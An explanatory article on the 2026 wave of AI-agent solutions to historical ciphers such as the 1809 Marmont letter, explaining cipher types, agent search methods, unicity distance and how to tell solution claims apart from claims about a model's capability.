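# Claims that AI has solved historical ciphers, and how to check them

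## Historical ciphers and the AI solutions announced in 2026

A historical cipher is a method of secret writing from before the computer age, which people worked by hand or, in the twentieth century, with machines. Esslinger (2024), in *Learning and Experiencing Cryptography with CrypTool and SageMath*, puts the cutoff at about the middle of the twentieth century. The surviving encrypted text is the ciphertext, and the readable text recovered from it is the plaintext. The key is the information that, together with the method, turns the ciphertext into the plaintext. Archives hold many ciphertexts whose keys nobody has found. Working out how to read them without already having the key is called cryptanalysis, or codebreaking.

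Starting at the end of August 2026, people using general-purpose AI models announced solutions to dozens of enciphered historical texts. The texts are diplomatic letters, military radio messages and puzzles in printed books, and their ciphers differ considerably in how they work and how to break them.

### The main kinds of cipher

Simple substitution replaces each letter with one fixed symbol. A key from Flanders dated 1596 shifts the alphabet by eleven places. In today's 26-letter alphabet, the same shift turns "attack" into LEELNV. The double t becomes a double E, and every a becomes an L. In a longer text, the most common symbols therefore reveal the most common letters.

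Homophonic substitution makes that count less useful by giving one letter several symbols. If e can be 17, 42 or 58, and s is 21, then "see" can become 21 42 17. A Hungarian key of 1703–1711 that Esslinger reproduces has four numbers for each of the most frequent letters and three for each of the rarest. Hiru News describes a letter from the Thirty Years' War whose writer used up to eight symbols for E. Some keys instead let one symbol stand for two letters, so the reader has to choose by context.

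Code words stand for whole words or names. In the Flanders key, A means the queen of England and 12 means Seville. Such lists became normal in Europe in the fifteenth century and later grew into thick codebooks. Clerks also added nulls, symbols that stand for nothing. In *The Farnese letter*, Klee (2026) gives an example from a letter that Cardinal Alessandro Farnese sent to Spain in 1542. The digits 73 4 57 4 9 03 5 read *dopo la*, Italian for "after the", and the 9 is a null. The manuscript has no consistent gaps between codes, so even a reader who has the key must work out where each code ends. The digits 73, for example, could be one code for d or two separate codes for n and m.

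In a book cipher, the numbers point to words or letters in a particular text. If the text is "To be, or not to be, that is the question" and each number stands for the first letter of a word, 8 4 1 3 reads "into". Frequency counts help little because t could be written as 1, 5, 7 or 9. Someone who finds the right text and the right way of counting can read the message with no further skill.

Transposition keeps the letters and changes their order. For example, writing ATTACKNOW in rows of three and copying out the columns gives AANTCOTKW. The German ADFGVX system of 1918 combined transposition with substitution. The operator replaced each letter with a pair of letters from the system's name, then wrote the result in rows and copied out the columns in an order set by a keyword.

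Rotor machines change the substitution with every letter. On the German Enigma, a plugboard swapped pairs of letters and three rotors turned as the operator typed, so AAA might come out as QTG. ZME Science's *AI would obliterate the Enigma code in minutes* puts the number of possible settings at over 150 quintillion. That figure is the product of the 60 ways to pick and order three rotors out of five, the 26³ = 17,576 starting positions, and the roughly 151 trillion ways to connect ten plugboard cables. The machine never turned a letter into itself, a weakness that codebreakers still use.

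### Who collects unsolved texts

Nobody keeps a complete register of unsolved ciphers. A few people and projects maintain lists, and the 2026 announcements lean on them heavily.

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, runs the website Cryptiana, which includes a list of unsolved ciphers, mostly from diplomatic and military archives, that he updates as solutions arrive. In February 2026, Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) reported that Sergey Ryabov had reconstructed the cipher used in a paragraph of a French ambassador's 1574 letter. The paragraph may have been too short to solve by analysis, but Ryabov found a 1578 letter by the same ambassador with the decipherment written in the margin, and worked from that.

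Klaus Schmeh, a German writer on cryptology, keeps a list of fifty unsolved encrypted messages on a science blog platform. One entry, number 46, covers some 20 unsolved ADFGVX radio messages, according to ScienceBlogs' *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages* (2017). At least two of the 2026 announcements concern items from Schmeh's list. One is a German radio message from 1918, as Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026) reported. The other is a short cipher by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart.

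The DECODE database is part of DECRYPT, a research programme that began in 2018. It stores images of ciphertexts and keys, along with transcriptions, details of the documents' origins and any decryptions. The Farnese letter is record 92 in the database. The main collection of Enigma traffic is Crypto Cellar Research, the website of the cryptanalyst Frode Weierud, which publishes German messages that nobody has broken.

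### How codebreakers published before general-purpose AI

Codebreakers used computers on historical ciphers long before 2026. They wrote or borrowed specialised programs, chose what to run them on, and corrected the results by hand. The linguist Michelle Waldispühl, who worked on the Thirty Years' War letter, told Hiru News that it was "very much back and forth between the machine and the human validator".

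In 1969 the Zodiac killer, a murderer in California whom the police never identified, mailed a 340-character ciphertext to a San Francisco newspaper. David Oranchak, Sam Blake and Jarl Van Eycke solved it in December 2020. The killer had combined homophonic substitution with an unusual reading order. Blake generated hundreds of thousands of candidate orders, and the team ran them through AZdecrypt, Van Eycke's codebreaking program. One order produced a few recognisable phrases, from which the three worked out the rest. The FBI confirmed the solution, and the team later described the key and the method in a paper.

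The second case is a set of more than 50 letters by Mary Stuart, Queen of Scots, from 1578 to 1584. The French National Library had filed them among Italian papers, with no sender or recipient. George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Tomokiyo needed over a year to transcribe, decipher and place about 150,000 symbols. The text turned out to be in French. According to Esslinger, the cipher used 191 different characters: homophones, nulls, well over 100 code words, a sign that cancelled the previous symbol and another that repeated it. The three published their work in the journal *Cryptologia* in 2023.

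This circle already usually published its solutions in journals, as Lasry, Niebel and colleagues did for German radio traffic of 1918 in *Deciphering ADFGVX messages from the Eastern Front of World War I* (2017). Sometimes a second solver checked the result. In August 2025 Ruth Selman posted a letter that William Perwich had sent from the French court in 1670. In late September she received two solutions, one from Matthew Brown and one from Lasry, Biermann and Tomokiyo together. According to Languagehat's *Perwich Letter Deciphered*, both made sense as a columnar transposition and contained court gossip that the Venetian ambassador had reported on the same day.

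General-purpose models still played a small part in the field in the first half of 2026. The *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (2026), from a June meeting, include 11 papers on AI, several of them about training models to read cipher symbols from images. In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, Antal, Pavuk and Zajac (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on encrypted postcards, most of which use simple substitution. In February, Tomokiyo posted a toy cipher from a Japanese television series that AI had failed to solve, according to Cryptiana (2026). The solver factors a large number into primes and reads the exponents as letters (5, 14, 9, 7, 13, 1 gives ENIGMA).

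### How an AI agent works on a cipher

Agents produced the solutions announced in late summer and autumn. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search, files and a code interpreter, and receives the result of each step before producing the next. A person supplies the goal, which can be as loose as "find an unsolved cipher and solve it".

The agent usually starts by looking for a transcription of the ciphertext, the date, the sender, the likely language and any record of failed attempts. It then uses this information and counts of the symbols to propose a method. In the Farnese letter, for example, the counts differ from those expected in a random stream of digits. Klee reports that the digit 7 makes up 17.5 percent of the text and the digit 1 only 3.1 percent, and that the pair 00 occurs six times where chance would produce about 117.

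Next the agent writes a program to search for the key. The program can't try every key, because even a simple substitution cipher with 26 letters has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. It starts from a random key, deciphers the text and scores the result. Then it swaps two letters of the key, scores the new decipherment, and keeps the swap if the score improves. It repeats the swapping and scoring many thousands of times, and starts again from another random key when swaps stop improving the score.

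The score measures how much the output resembles the expected language. A common choice is

S = Σ log P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₄, xᵢ₋₃, xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th letter of the trial plaintext and P is the probability of that letter after the four before it. The probabilities come from a large body of text in the right language. Italian-looking output gets a higher S than gibberish, even when half the words are still wrong, and this lets the search improve a key bit by bit.

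Klee's search for the Farnese key is a good example of these techniques, which are older than the agents. The scoring model used about 4.9 million letters of Italian text, most of them from Machiavelli, Castiglione and Vasari, with about 720,000 from an edition that includes correspondence from Farnese's own office. An outer search changed the key while an inner search looked for the best way to divide the digits into codes. Earlier attempts with several other cipher designs of the period had produced nothing readable.

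That last step, trying again, is much of the work. A poor best score may mean the wrong language, the wrong type of cipher or a bad transcription, and the agent has to change one of these assumptions and rerun the program. The search also depends on the cipher. For a book cipher, the agent tries different texts and ways of counting. For Enigma, it can use a crib, a word or phrase it guesses is in the plaintext, and discard every position where a letter of the crib lines up with the same letter in the ciphertext, because Enigma never encrypts a letter as itself. It then tests which machine settings are consistent with the crib at each remaining position.

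Little of this is new cryptanalysis. Unlike a program such as AZdecrypt, a single AI system does the reading, guessing and programming, and keeps working for hours. Carter Church, who used an AI agent on an 1809 letter, said that "what AI mostly brings is persistence" (*AI cracks centuries-old ciphers in historical archives*, AFP report in The Straits Times, 2026).

### The announcements of 2026

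The best-documented announcements, by date, are these:

- **31 August:** Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with two book ciphers by Urquhart, from 1652 and 1653.
- **17 September:** Weierud (2026), in *The MVUEH Break*, credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a German Army Enigma message of July 1941, which Carter Leffer had submitted for checking.
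- **17 September:** A developer who goes by "prinz" credits GPT-6 Astra with the German radio message of November 1918, as Tech Times UK reported.
- **24 September:** Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, describes using GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to decode seventeenth-century letters.
- **30 September:** Church credits GPT-6 Astra with the 1809 letter to Marshal Marmont, one of Napoleon's commanders, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*.

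This is a small part of the total. By 16 October, The Straits Times was reporting dozens of new solutions, and Tomokiyo said that AI had cracked most of the Cryptiana list since mid-September.

### Solution claims and capability claims

An announcement that AI has solved a historical cipher usually makes two claims: that the proposed plaintext and key are correct (the solution claim), and that a particular AI model found them with a stated amount of human help (the capability claim). The two claims rest on different evidence, though people tend to accept or reject them together.

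Suppose a museum puts a merchant's letter from 1794 online, with 300 numbers in place of its main paragraph. A user posts a French plaintext and writes that a model solved the letter overnight without any help. Each number stands for the first letter of a word in a 1793 almanac, so anyone with a copy can check the solution. The letters spell fluent French about a shipment of silk, and the harbour records list that shipment in the same week. This evidence confirms that the solution is correct, but not that a model found it without help.

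Later the user publishes the full log of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and pages the model opened. It shows that the first three runs produced nonsense. Before the fourth, the user told the model that the merchant had owned this almanac. During that run the model also opened a 1911 local history journal that prints the first two lines unencrypted. Every letter of the plaintext is still correct, but the claim about the model's capability is false as posted.

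Suppose the log shows a single prompt and no help, but the text only reads as French if one skips every fourth number and respells half the words. The model has not found a solution, so both the solution claim and the capability claim fail, even if the user described the run honestly. Checking a plaintext can therefore refute a capability claim but cannot confirm one. To confirm it, a reader needs at least the log, and preferably a re-run in which someone gives the same model the same task, tools and budget.

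## What it means for a cipher to be unsolved

A cipher is listed as unsolved when the person who keeps the list doesn't know of a solution. Experts may have tried and failed, or hardly anyone may have tried. The key may be in an archive where nobody has connected it with the text, or someone may have solved the cipher years ago and few people noticed. Headlines call all of these ciphers unsolved, but a model that solves one has shown something different in each case.

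### Four ways for a text to stay unread

Amateurs and police codebreakers worked on the Zodiac killer's 340-character message for 51 years, in the later years with special software. A model that solves a text with that history has done what skilled people with good tools could not, and no single cipher can give stronger evidence of ability. But the tools matter, because a text that someone failed to solve with pencil and paper in 1920 may be easy to solve with a laptop.

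Among the 2026 announcements, the German radio message of 1918 comes fairly close to this. Specialists had already worked on German messages in the same system, and some remained unsolved. prinz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* that there was also a public list of known keys. If the model found a new key, it got further with this message than the specialists had, but the achievement is smaller if the key was already on that list.

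Many other texts have hardly been attempted. In November 2023 Cryptiana reported that Lasry had solved 15 ciphers from undeciphered papers in the French National Library. Most of them had never been on Tomokiyo's list. Lasry has also deciphered a batch of 21 unsolved messages, according to Schmeh's *21 previously unsolved encryptions solved*. One specialist with good software could solve dozens of these texts, so they had probably stayed unsolved more because few people had tried than because no method existed. A model that solves such a text is doing a competent specialist's work. That is very useful to a historian who has no specialist to ask, but it doesn't show that the model is better than the specialists.

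Sometimes the key or the plaintext already exists somewhere. Ryabov could read the French ambassador Danzay's letter of 1574 because another letter had the decipherment in its margin. Cryptiana's *An Imperial Diplomat Resists Updating Ciphers (1646)* (2026) recounts how two researchers came across the plaintext of Kryptos K4, the unsolved part of a sculpture at CIA headquarters, among the sculptor's papers in a public archive. A model that makes a connection like this has searched and matched documents well, but it may have done no codebreaking.

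A published solution can also be overlooked, even by the person who published it. In April 2026, Tomokiyo discovered that a solution he had just treated as new had been on his own website since 2023, as Cryptiana reported. If a model produces a solution to a cipher like that, it may have found the old one online or been trained on it. If it deciphered the text independently, the result is still good evidence of codebreaking ability, though the model was not the first to read the text.

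### The 1809 letter to Marmont

The letter that Carter Church decoded with GPT-6 Astra belongs mostly with the texts that few people had tried to solve, although part of its key was already public.

In March 1809 France expected a war with Austria. Marmont had about 13,000 men in Dalmatia, across the Adriatic from Italy, with Austrian territory between them and every other French army. On 16 March Napoleon told his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send Marmont the positions of all French and allied forces, written in cipher and carried by an intelligent officer. The surviving letter is either the one Eugène sent or another written to carry out the same order. It opens with a line of ordinary French that mentions earlier letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th of the month. After that it has 24 rows of two-digit numbers, stray letters and invented symbols.

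The cipher is homophonic. Church (2026), in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809*, counts 1,300 units and 155 different signs, 29 of which stand for whole words such as *de*, *que* and *général*. The only known reproduction is a plate in a 1969 French army history journal, which the academic archive Persée has put online. The online image measures 1,202 by 1,836 pixels, or about nineteen pixels per sign, and carries the wrong date. Tomokiyo's entry quoted only the opening line and gave the year as 1807.

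Church had never broken a cipher before. He picked this one after reading the notes of Daniel Bourdeau, another solver who apparently uses general-purpose models. Bourdeau had given up because he couldn't find the ciphertext.

No transcription existed, so Astra made one first. It cut the plate into rows, gave a provisional label to every mark that looked different, 175 in all, and then worked out which of them were the same sign in slightly different handwriting. It started the key from a partial table by Daniel Tant, a French historian of cryptology, which gives 33 letter values for this cipher and covers 435 of the 1,300 units, or about a third. With a third of the letters known, *les troupes* might look like ·E· T····E·, which is far from readable but a good start for a search program.

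The search used simulated annealing, a version of the swap-and-score method that sometimes accepts a worse key to avoid getting stuck. It scored keys using letter patterns from Hugo, Dumas and the memoirs of Marmont himself. When a sign kept spoiling otherwise good French, the model tested whether it stood for a whole word. It kept a proposed value only if it also worked everywhere else the sign occurred.

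Church told Live Science that he had given the model one prompt and one image, but his own write-up lists two starting files, the plate and Tant's table. The "Rosetta Stone" in Live Science's headline refers to AI as a tool for reading old messages. In this case, the closest thing to a Rosetta Stone was Tant's table, and the model still had to work out the other 865 units.

The six hours in the headlines are the model's running time. Church also spent some evenings going over the work and then asked Tomokiyo to verify it, according to The Straits Times. Tomokiyo checked the solution, marked the entry as solved and changed its date from 1807 to 1809, according to Church's account in 凤凰网's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026). This check is valuable because Tomokiyo knows the French ciphers of the period well.

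### Why 200 years is the wrong measure

The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) is worded as if people had needed 217 years to solve the cipher and the machine had needed 6 hours. Blick's *L'IA résout une énigme napoléonienne indéchiffrable depuis 200 ans* (2026) goes further and calls the letter undecipherable.

Church told AFP that ciphers like this one "often sit unattended" because historians "have more important problems to solve". He had good reason to make the problem sound hard, so I expect he was being honest.

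The record also supports the view that nobody had tried to break this letter's cipher. The text has been in print for only 57 of the letter's 217 years, and before 1969 only someone with access to the original could have tried. Bourdeau stopped before any codebreaking began. 凤凰网 reports that many people had studied this cipher system, and Tant's table shows that at least one person had, but studying the system is not the same as trying to read this letter and failing. AFP estimates that the job could have taken weeks without digital tools. The fair comparison is therefore between some weeks of skilled work that nobody had done and six hours of model time plus Church's evenings.

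Age is a poor guide in general, as four texts show:

| Text | Age when solved | What had held it up | What opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzay's letter, 1574 | about 450 years | Perhaps too short for analysis | Another letter with the decipherment in its margin |
| Perwich's letter, 1670 | 355 years | The printed edition of 1903 left the cipher out | Two independent solutions within eight weeks of a public challenge |
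| Letter to Marmont, 1809 | 217 years | No transcription and one poor reproduction | GPT-6 Astra, starting from 33 known letter values |
| Zodiac message, 1969 | 51 years | An unusual reading order on top of homophones | A search through hundreds of thousands of reading orders |

The youngest of the four had taken by far the most work.

Records of attempts are a better guide than age to how hard a cipher is, provided they include what people tried. Cryptiana's *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (2025) gives an example. Before anyone solved the Perwich letter, Tomokiyo tried various grid sizes by hand, looking without success for one that would put each Q next to a U, as English spelling requires. Biermann then suggested that each line of the ciphertext was one column of the grid, with meaningless letters added at the end. Lasry ran his solver on that idea the next day and recovered most of the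 text. Matthew Brown, working alone, had also noticed that only the first 21 letters of each line counted. An expert's failure may therefore mean only that the expert hadn't yet had the right idea. Failure becomes strong evidence of difficulty when several people have tried different ideas with good software.

A public challenge helps because it has a starting date and draws in people who would otherwise never see the text. Fame is a rougher sign. According to the Cryptologic Foundation's *Cryptologic Bytes*, Elonka Dunin's list of unsolved codes tries to rank them by fame, using a loose formula that counts how often people have written about a cipher and how many search results it has. A famous cipher has probably attracted many attempts, but the formula doesn't measure their number or quality.

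The text itself also gives some idea of how hard a cipher is to solve. In a homophonic cipher, the more often a sign occurs, the more a solver can learn about it. Each sign occurs about eight times on average in the Marmont letter and almost 800 times in Mary Stuart's letters. The Zodiac message has 63 different symbols, which occur about five times each on average. These averages leave out a lot, such as how many signs stand for words, but they are a better guide to difficulty than the date on the letter.

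### What happened to Tomokiyo's list

Tomokiyo's statement that AI cracked most of his list after mid-September is the best available measure of the whole wave. The wave probably began somewhat before mid-September, since Church wrote on 18 September that Bourdeau had read or partly read more than thirty ciphers from such lists in the previous few weeks. Neither figure is broken down by model, cipher type or length, so it is hard to say whether the models did as well on short texts and large codebooks as on long homophonic letters.

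Ciphers on the list were solved so quickly probably both because the models are very good and because much of the list only needed someone with time to work on it. The list also suited an AI agent unusually well. Breen argues that models do best on historical problems that experts have already identified, with digitised data and an answer that can be clearly proved or disproved. Tomokiyo had spent decades identifying such problems and digitising much of the data. His entry on the Marmont letter, for instance, described the system and mentioned that Marmont used a code of only about 150 entries in 1811, which suggested that the letter's code was small too.

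Some ciphers on the list remain unsolved, and Tomokiyo told AFP that they could stay that way for years because there is less relevant data to help AI with them. His posts from autumn 2025 give two examples of such a shortage. He thought that a French minister's letter of 1657 might be too short for cryptanalysis. For a letter from Marshal Berthier to Napoleon in 1812, only one page was available, and the code appeared to have 1,200 entries. Most entries in a code of that size would occur once on a page or not at all, which leaves little for a frequency count or a search program to work with. Whether or not these two letters were solved later that autumn, better reasoning alone can't make up for missing data, and a better model would still need another letter in the same code, or the codebook.

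Other texts may have no solution. Breen gave GPT-6 Astra a book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee and his medium Edward Kelley wrote in what they called an angelic language. According to the model's output, the book was not in code and consisted almost entirely of nonsense syllables. Breen found this plausible because he considers Kelley a charlatan.

The word "unsolved" should mean more from now on. Before 2026, an obscure diplomatic letter could stay on the list of unsolved ciphers because nobody had spent a week on it. Many people with strong models have now gone through the list, so the remaining texts have probably faced at least one serious attempt. That makes the next solution better evidence about the model that finds it, as long as people record their failures. Bourdeau's note on the Marmont letter was a useful record of this kind because Church learned from it that the obstacle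 was a missing image.

### How to look for an earlier solution

A similar confusion arose in mathematics in October 2025. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the more than a thousand problems left behind by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature, but said that finding them was hard too.

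The solutions were real, but the claim about what the model had done was wrong. Models have since proved Erdős problems with no known earlier proof, so the episode doesn't show what they can do today. It does show how easily people mistake one list-keeper's knowledge for the state of a whole field, and Tomokiyo's list works much like Bloom's.

For a cipher, the search starts with identifying the document by its archive, shelfmark, page, sender, recipient and date. The search needs to allow for variation in dates and names. A search for letters to Marmont from 1807 would have missed material from 1809, and one imperial commander appears in catalogues as Gasto, Guasto and Vasto.

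A database label is not enough to establish that a cipher is unsolved. The DECODE database marked 28 letters from Juan Manuel, an ambassador of Emperor Charles V, as "Non-decrypted", but Tomokiyo noticed that the images of 26 of them show the first page of a decipherment. He advises people to check for a plaintext before they start work.

Printed editions are the next place to look, especially calendars, which are volumes of summaries of archive documents. Tomokiyo listed a 1527 letter from Juan Perez to Charles V as unsolved, then found that a calendar of Spanish state papers seemed to include it. But editions can also leave out ciphered text. The 1903 edition of Perwich's despatches summarises the 1670 letter but omits the paragraph in cipher, with no note of the omission, and a reader could easily conclude that the letter never contained any cipher.

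Checking the same writer's other letters, and those of predecessors and successors in the post, can also help. The Perez letter turned out to use Manuel's cipher, which Tomokiyo had reconstructed a day earlier. Partial keys like Tant's turn up this way too.

Once there is a proposed plaintext, a searcher can look for its words, which earlier searchers could not do. A distinctive phrase or an unusual combination of names may lead to an old edition or a forgotten blog post. The search should cover translations and older spellings.

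Two sources may conflict over whether a cipher has been solved. AFIO's *We have a winner in the Armstrong Madison encrypted letter contest* (2025), from an association of former American intelligence officers, presents a plaintext in which the diplomat John Armstrong complains about French treatment of American ships. Five months later, after the editor of James Madison's papers asked codebreakers for help, Tomokiyo described a letter of 20 February 1808 from Armstrong to Madison as still unsolved. The sources conflict only if this is the contest letter, in which case either the winning solution is wrong or the editor and Tomokiyo had missed a correct one. Comparing the first few numbers of the two ciphertexts would show whether the letters are the same.

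A model can do much of the search for earlier solutions, and may do it better than a person, but somebody has to check what it found. In its account of the Urquhart solution, the testing company Vals AI says it told Claude Fable 5.1 to avoid ciphers that already had solutions. The instruction is sensible, but it leaves the model to decide what counts as unsolved, so a person still has to repeat the search before announcing a first solution.

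## When a proposed decipherment is correct

A plaintext can read well and still be wrong. LEELNV, for example, is the word "attack" with every letter moved eleven places along the alphabet. If the writer is known to have shifted the alphabet, only one of the 26 possible shifts gives an English word. But someone who allows any simple substitution could also read LEELNV as "attach", "attain", "assail" or "effect". All five words have the same pattern of repeated letters, so nothing in the ciphertext shows which one the writer meant.

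A proposed solution is more trustworthy when fewer other solutions would have looked just as good. It is almost certainly right if no other key gives sensible text, but fluent output is very weak evidence if thousands of keys can produce it.

### How much text a solution needs

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long a ciphertext has to be before only one sensible plaintext is likely to fit. Cryptologists call this length the unicity distance.

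The calculation starts with the entropy of the key, H(K). If all keys are equally likely, H(K) in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible keys. Simple substitution has 26! keys, so H(K) = log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits.

Checking a proposed decipherment also requires a measure of how predictable the language is. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information. In ordinary English each letter adds only about 1.5 bits, because a reader can often guess what comes next. The difference, D ≈ 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. A random string of n letters therefore makes sense with a probability of about 2^(−3.2n).

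A wrong key turns the ciphertext into something close to a random string. The expected number of wrong keys that nevertheless give sensible text is therefore

2^H(K) × 2^(−Dn) = 2^(H(K) − Dn).

This number falls to one when n reaches the unicity distance, U = H(K)/D. For simple substitution in English, U = 88.4/3.2 ≈ 28 letters. At 20 letters, about 22 million wrong keys still give sensible English, though many differ only in letters the text never uses. At 40 letters, the expected number of such keys is about 1/(800 billion).

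At the unicity distance (U), one wrong solution may still fit, so a solver needs a longer ciphertext. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, uses a redundancy (D) of 3.53 bits, which puts U at 25 letters. He then applies a formula by the cryptologist James Reeds, which adds 20/D letters and gives 99.8 percent confidence at about 31 letters. He also considers a stricter standard of 50 percent above U, or about 38 letters.

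Solvers have tested the Playfair cipher, which encrypts letters in pairs using a five-by-five square, on messages close to its unicity distance. Cipher Deavours, an American cryptologist, estimated that distance at 22.69 letters in 1977. Klaus Schmeh later set a series of Playfair challenges on his blog, and solvers read messages of 50, 40, 30, 28 and 26 letters. The next two, of 24 and 22 letters, were much harder. In *New records for Playfair solutions*, Bean and Helm describe scoring billions of candidates for each. Among the best were "gifts bestowed to her family" for the 24-letter message and "would everyone care for it" for the 22-letter one.

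Both were wrong. Schmeh, who knew the answers, told Bean and Helm that one of their language models had ranked the correct texts in the top 5,000 and the top 2,000. After a long manual search, they settled on "money is hidden behind hut" and "find dead drops below bridge". They concluded that identifying the 24-letter text as the intended one was impossible in practice, even though it is longer than Deavours's limit. The same model had ranked the 26-letter message, "wait for further instructions", first.

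Part of the trouble was that the two shorter messages leave out words like "the", which makes them less predictable than ordinary English. The unicity distance also depends on the redundancy, D. A Playfair square has 24! keys, or 79 bits, so Deavours's figure implies a redundancy of about 3.5 bits per letter. At 3.2 bits, the unicity distance would be 24.7 letters, just above the length of the challenge that caused the trouble.

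The formula holds only if the solver knows the method, has the exact ciphertext and can expect ordinary language. An unknown method adds to the key, and copying errors or odd spelling reduce the redundancy, so the solver needs more text. A memorable key reduces the amount needed. Shapiro calculates that a random 16-letter key, used repeatedly, needs about 21 letters of text, but a 16-letter phrase such as "Napier was cunning" needs only about 5, because there are far fewer such phrases. The unicity distance doesn't measure how easy the key is to find. Shapiro estimates that a solver who relies only on the frequencies of three-letter groups needs about 63 letters for a simple substitution.

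The 1809 letter to Marmont passes this test easily. Suppose that 126 of its 155 signs could each stand for any of 26 letters, and the other 29 for any of 1,000 common words. The key then has about 880 bits. This is probably far too high, because clerks didn't assign signs at random, but it still gives a unicity distance of only about 275 units, and the letter has 1,300. The same calculation works for Urquhart's book ciphers, where the key is the choice of text, and for Enigma, where the key is the machine settings.

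A long text makes the solution as a whole secure, but a sign that occurs only once or twice can still have the wrong value. Láng writes in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* that a codebreaker often can't determine the last one or two symbols in a code.

### What free choices cost

Solvers also make choices that they don't think of as part of the key, such as trying another language, skipping a letter that spoils a word, or accepting an unusual spelling of a name. Shapiro argues that solvers have to count every arbitrary step as part of the key.

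One of Shapiro's examples is a note that a reader wrote, probably in 1597, in the margin of Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*. The note reads "YB: YRFGRE". Shifting the 24-letter alphabet of the time by twelve places gives "LO: LESTER", for Lord Leicester, a favourite of Queen Elizabeth. Of the 110 billion possible eight-letter strings, Shapiro generously counts 10,000 as plausible notes. With only 24 possible shifts, the chance that any of them produces a plausible note by accident is 1 in 458,000, so the solution is convincing even though the text is very short.

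If the solver had allowed any simple substitution, the note's six different letters could have stood for plaintext letters in about 97 million ways. On Shapiro's other figures, about nine of the 10,000 plausible notes should then fit by chance. One wrong solution that fits is "to tender", with T for Y, O for B, E for R, N for F, D for G and R for E. It is good English and uses every letter consistently. It fits only because the solver has more freedom, since the ciphertext is the same as before.

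At a redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter, some common choices cost this much:

| Free choice | Cost | Extra text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 4 languages | 2 bits | About 1 letter |
| Any of 1,000 methods | 10 bits | About 3 letters |
| A million runs with different settings | 20 bits | About 6 letters |
| Dropping any 10 letters out of 100 | 44 bits | About 14 letters |
| Rearranging the letters of each five-letter word | 1.4 bits per letter | About three quarters more |
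| Picking each letter from any of 10 positions | 3.3 bits per letter | No length is enough |
| Choosing a new key letter for every letter | 4.7 bits per letter | No length is enough |

The table implies that an AI agent can try thousands of methods overnight without adding much risk of a false solution, if the text is long enough. Even a million attempts add only 20 bits to the evidence needed, which hardly matters for a letter with 1,300 signs but matters a great deal for a text with 13.

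Choices that the solver makes anew for each letter are much worse. If they add c bits of freedom per letter, the unicity distance becomes H(K)/(D − c), and once c reaches D, more text doesn't help. Shapiro describes a 14-line French poem whose lines' first letters spell THOMAS SEBILLET, the name of its hidden author. He finds this convincing because there are only about ten places where a reader would look for such a name. If a reader could take any of the first ten letters of each line, there would be 10¹⁴ ways to read the poem, and almost any name could turn up.

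Trying a method on a text that can't contain the message shows how much freedom the method allows. The literary scholar R. H. Winnick claimed that Shakespeare had hidden the name Wriothesley in the *Sonnets*, because three lines contain enough letters to spell it twice. He then counted such lines in sonnets by other poets and found about as many. Winnick still maintained his claim, although, as Shapiro points out, this result is conclusive evidence against it.

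Láng tells a similar story about the Bible Code, a supposed set of prophecies spelled out by evenly spaced letters in the Hebrew Bible. Its promoter, Michael Drosnin, said he would consider it a serious objection if critics found assassinations in *Moby Dick*. The mathematician Brendan McKay and his colleagues soon found those of Leon Trotsky, Indira Gandhi and several others in the novel.

Codebreakers have long dealt with claims like these. According to *What Counts as a Cipher?* (Colombo, 2026), claims that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's works and hid proof of it in them helped shape what people count as a cipher today. The American codebreakers William and Elizebeth Friedman examined these claims at Riverbank Laboratories early in their careers.

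### Independent confirmation

The case for a decipherment is strongest when evidence from outside the solution supports it. The simplest test is to use the key on text that wasn't used to find it. For example, a solver can work out the key from the first half of a letter and then use it unchanged to read the second half. The solver has no free choices left at that stage, so even a few lines of readable text are strong evidence. A second letter in the same cipher is better still, because the solver can't have adjusted the key to suit it.

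The decipherment of *The Subtelty of Witches*, an encrypted book in the British Library, passed this kind of test. PuzzCulture's *Cracking the Cipher of “The Subtelty of Witches” Was Just the Beginning!* (2026) recounts how two amateurs, Kat Saturn and Rian Hagebeuk, studied the book. One simple substitution works throughout. Despite the title, the plaintext is a list of Latin and Dutch verbs from a known dictionary, so any reader can compare the two.

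A surviving key or an old decipherment can immediately show whether a proposed solution is correct, as the plaintext in the margin of Danzay's 1578 letter did. Unencrypted parts of a document also help, such as a heading that gives the date, addressee or length of the message. A solution that contradicts the heading is probably wrong.

Historical facts in the plaintext also support a decipherment, if the solver didn't know them. The court gossip in the Perwich letter is good evidence of this kind because the Venetian ambassador also reported it. This test is harder to apply to an AI model, because its training data may include an enormous number of history books, and a correct date or a plausible general's name in its plaintext could come from those. A fact from an unpublished document is much better evidence, as is a detail that looked wrong at first and that a historian later confirmed.

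Agreement between two solvers is evidence only to the extent that they worked independently. If both started from the same partial key, they could share its mistakes. Two runs of the same model could also make the same wrong guess, especially if a famous name or well-known phrase happens to fit.

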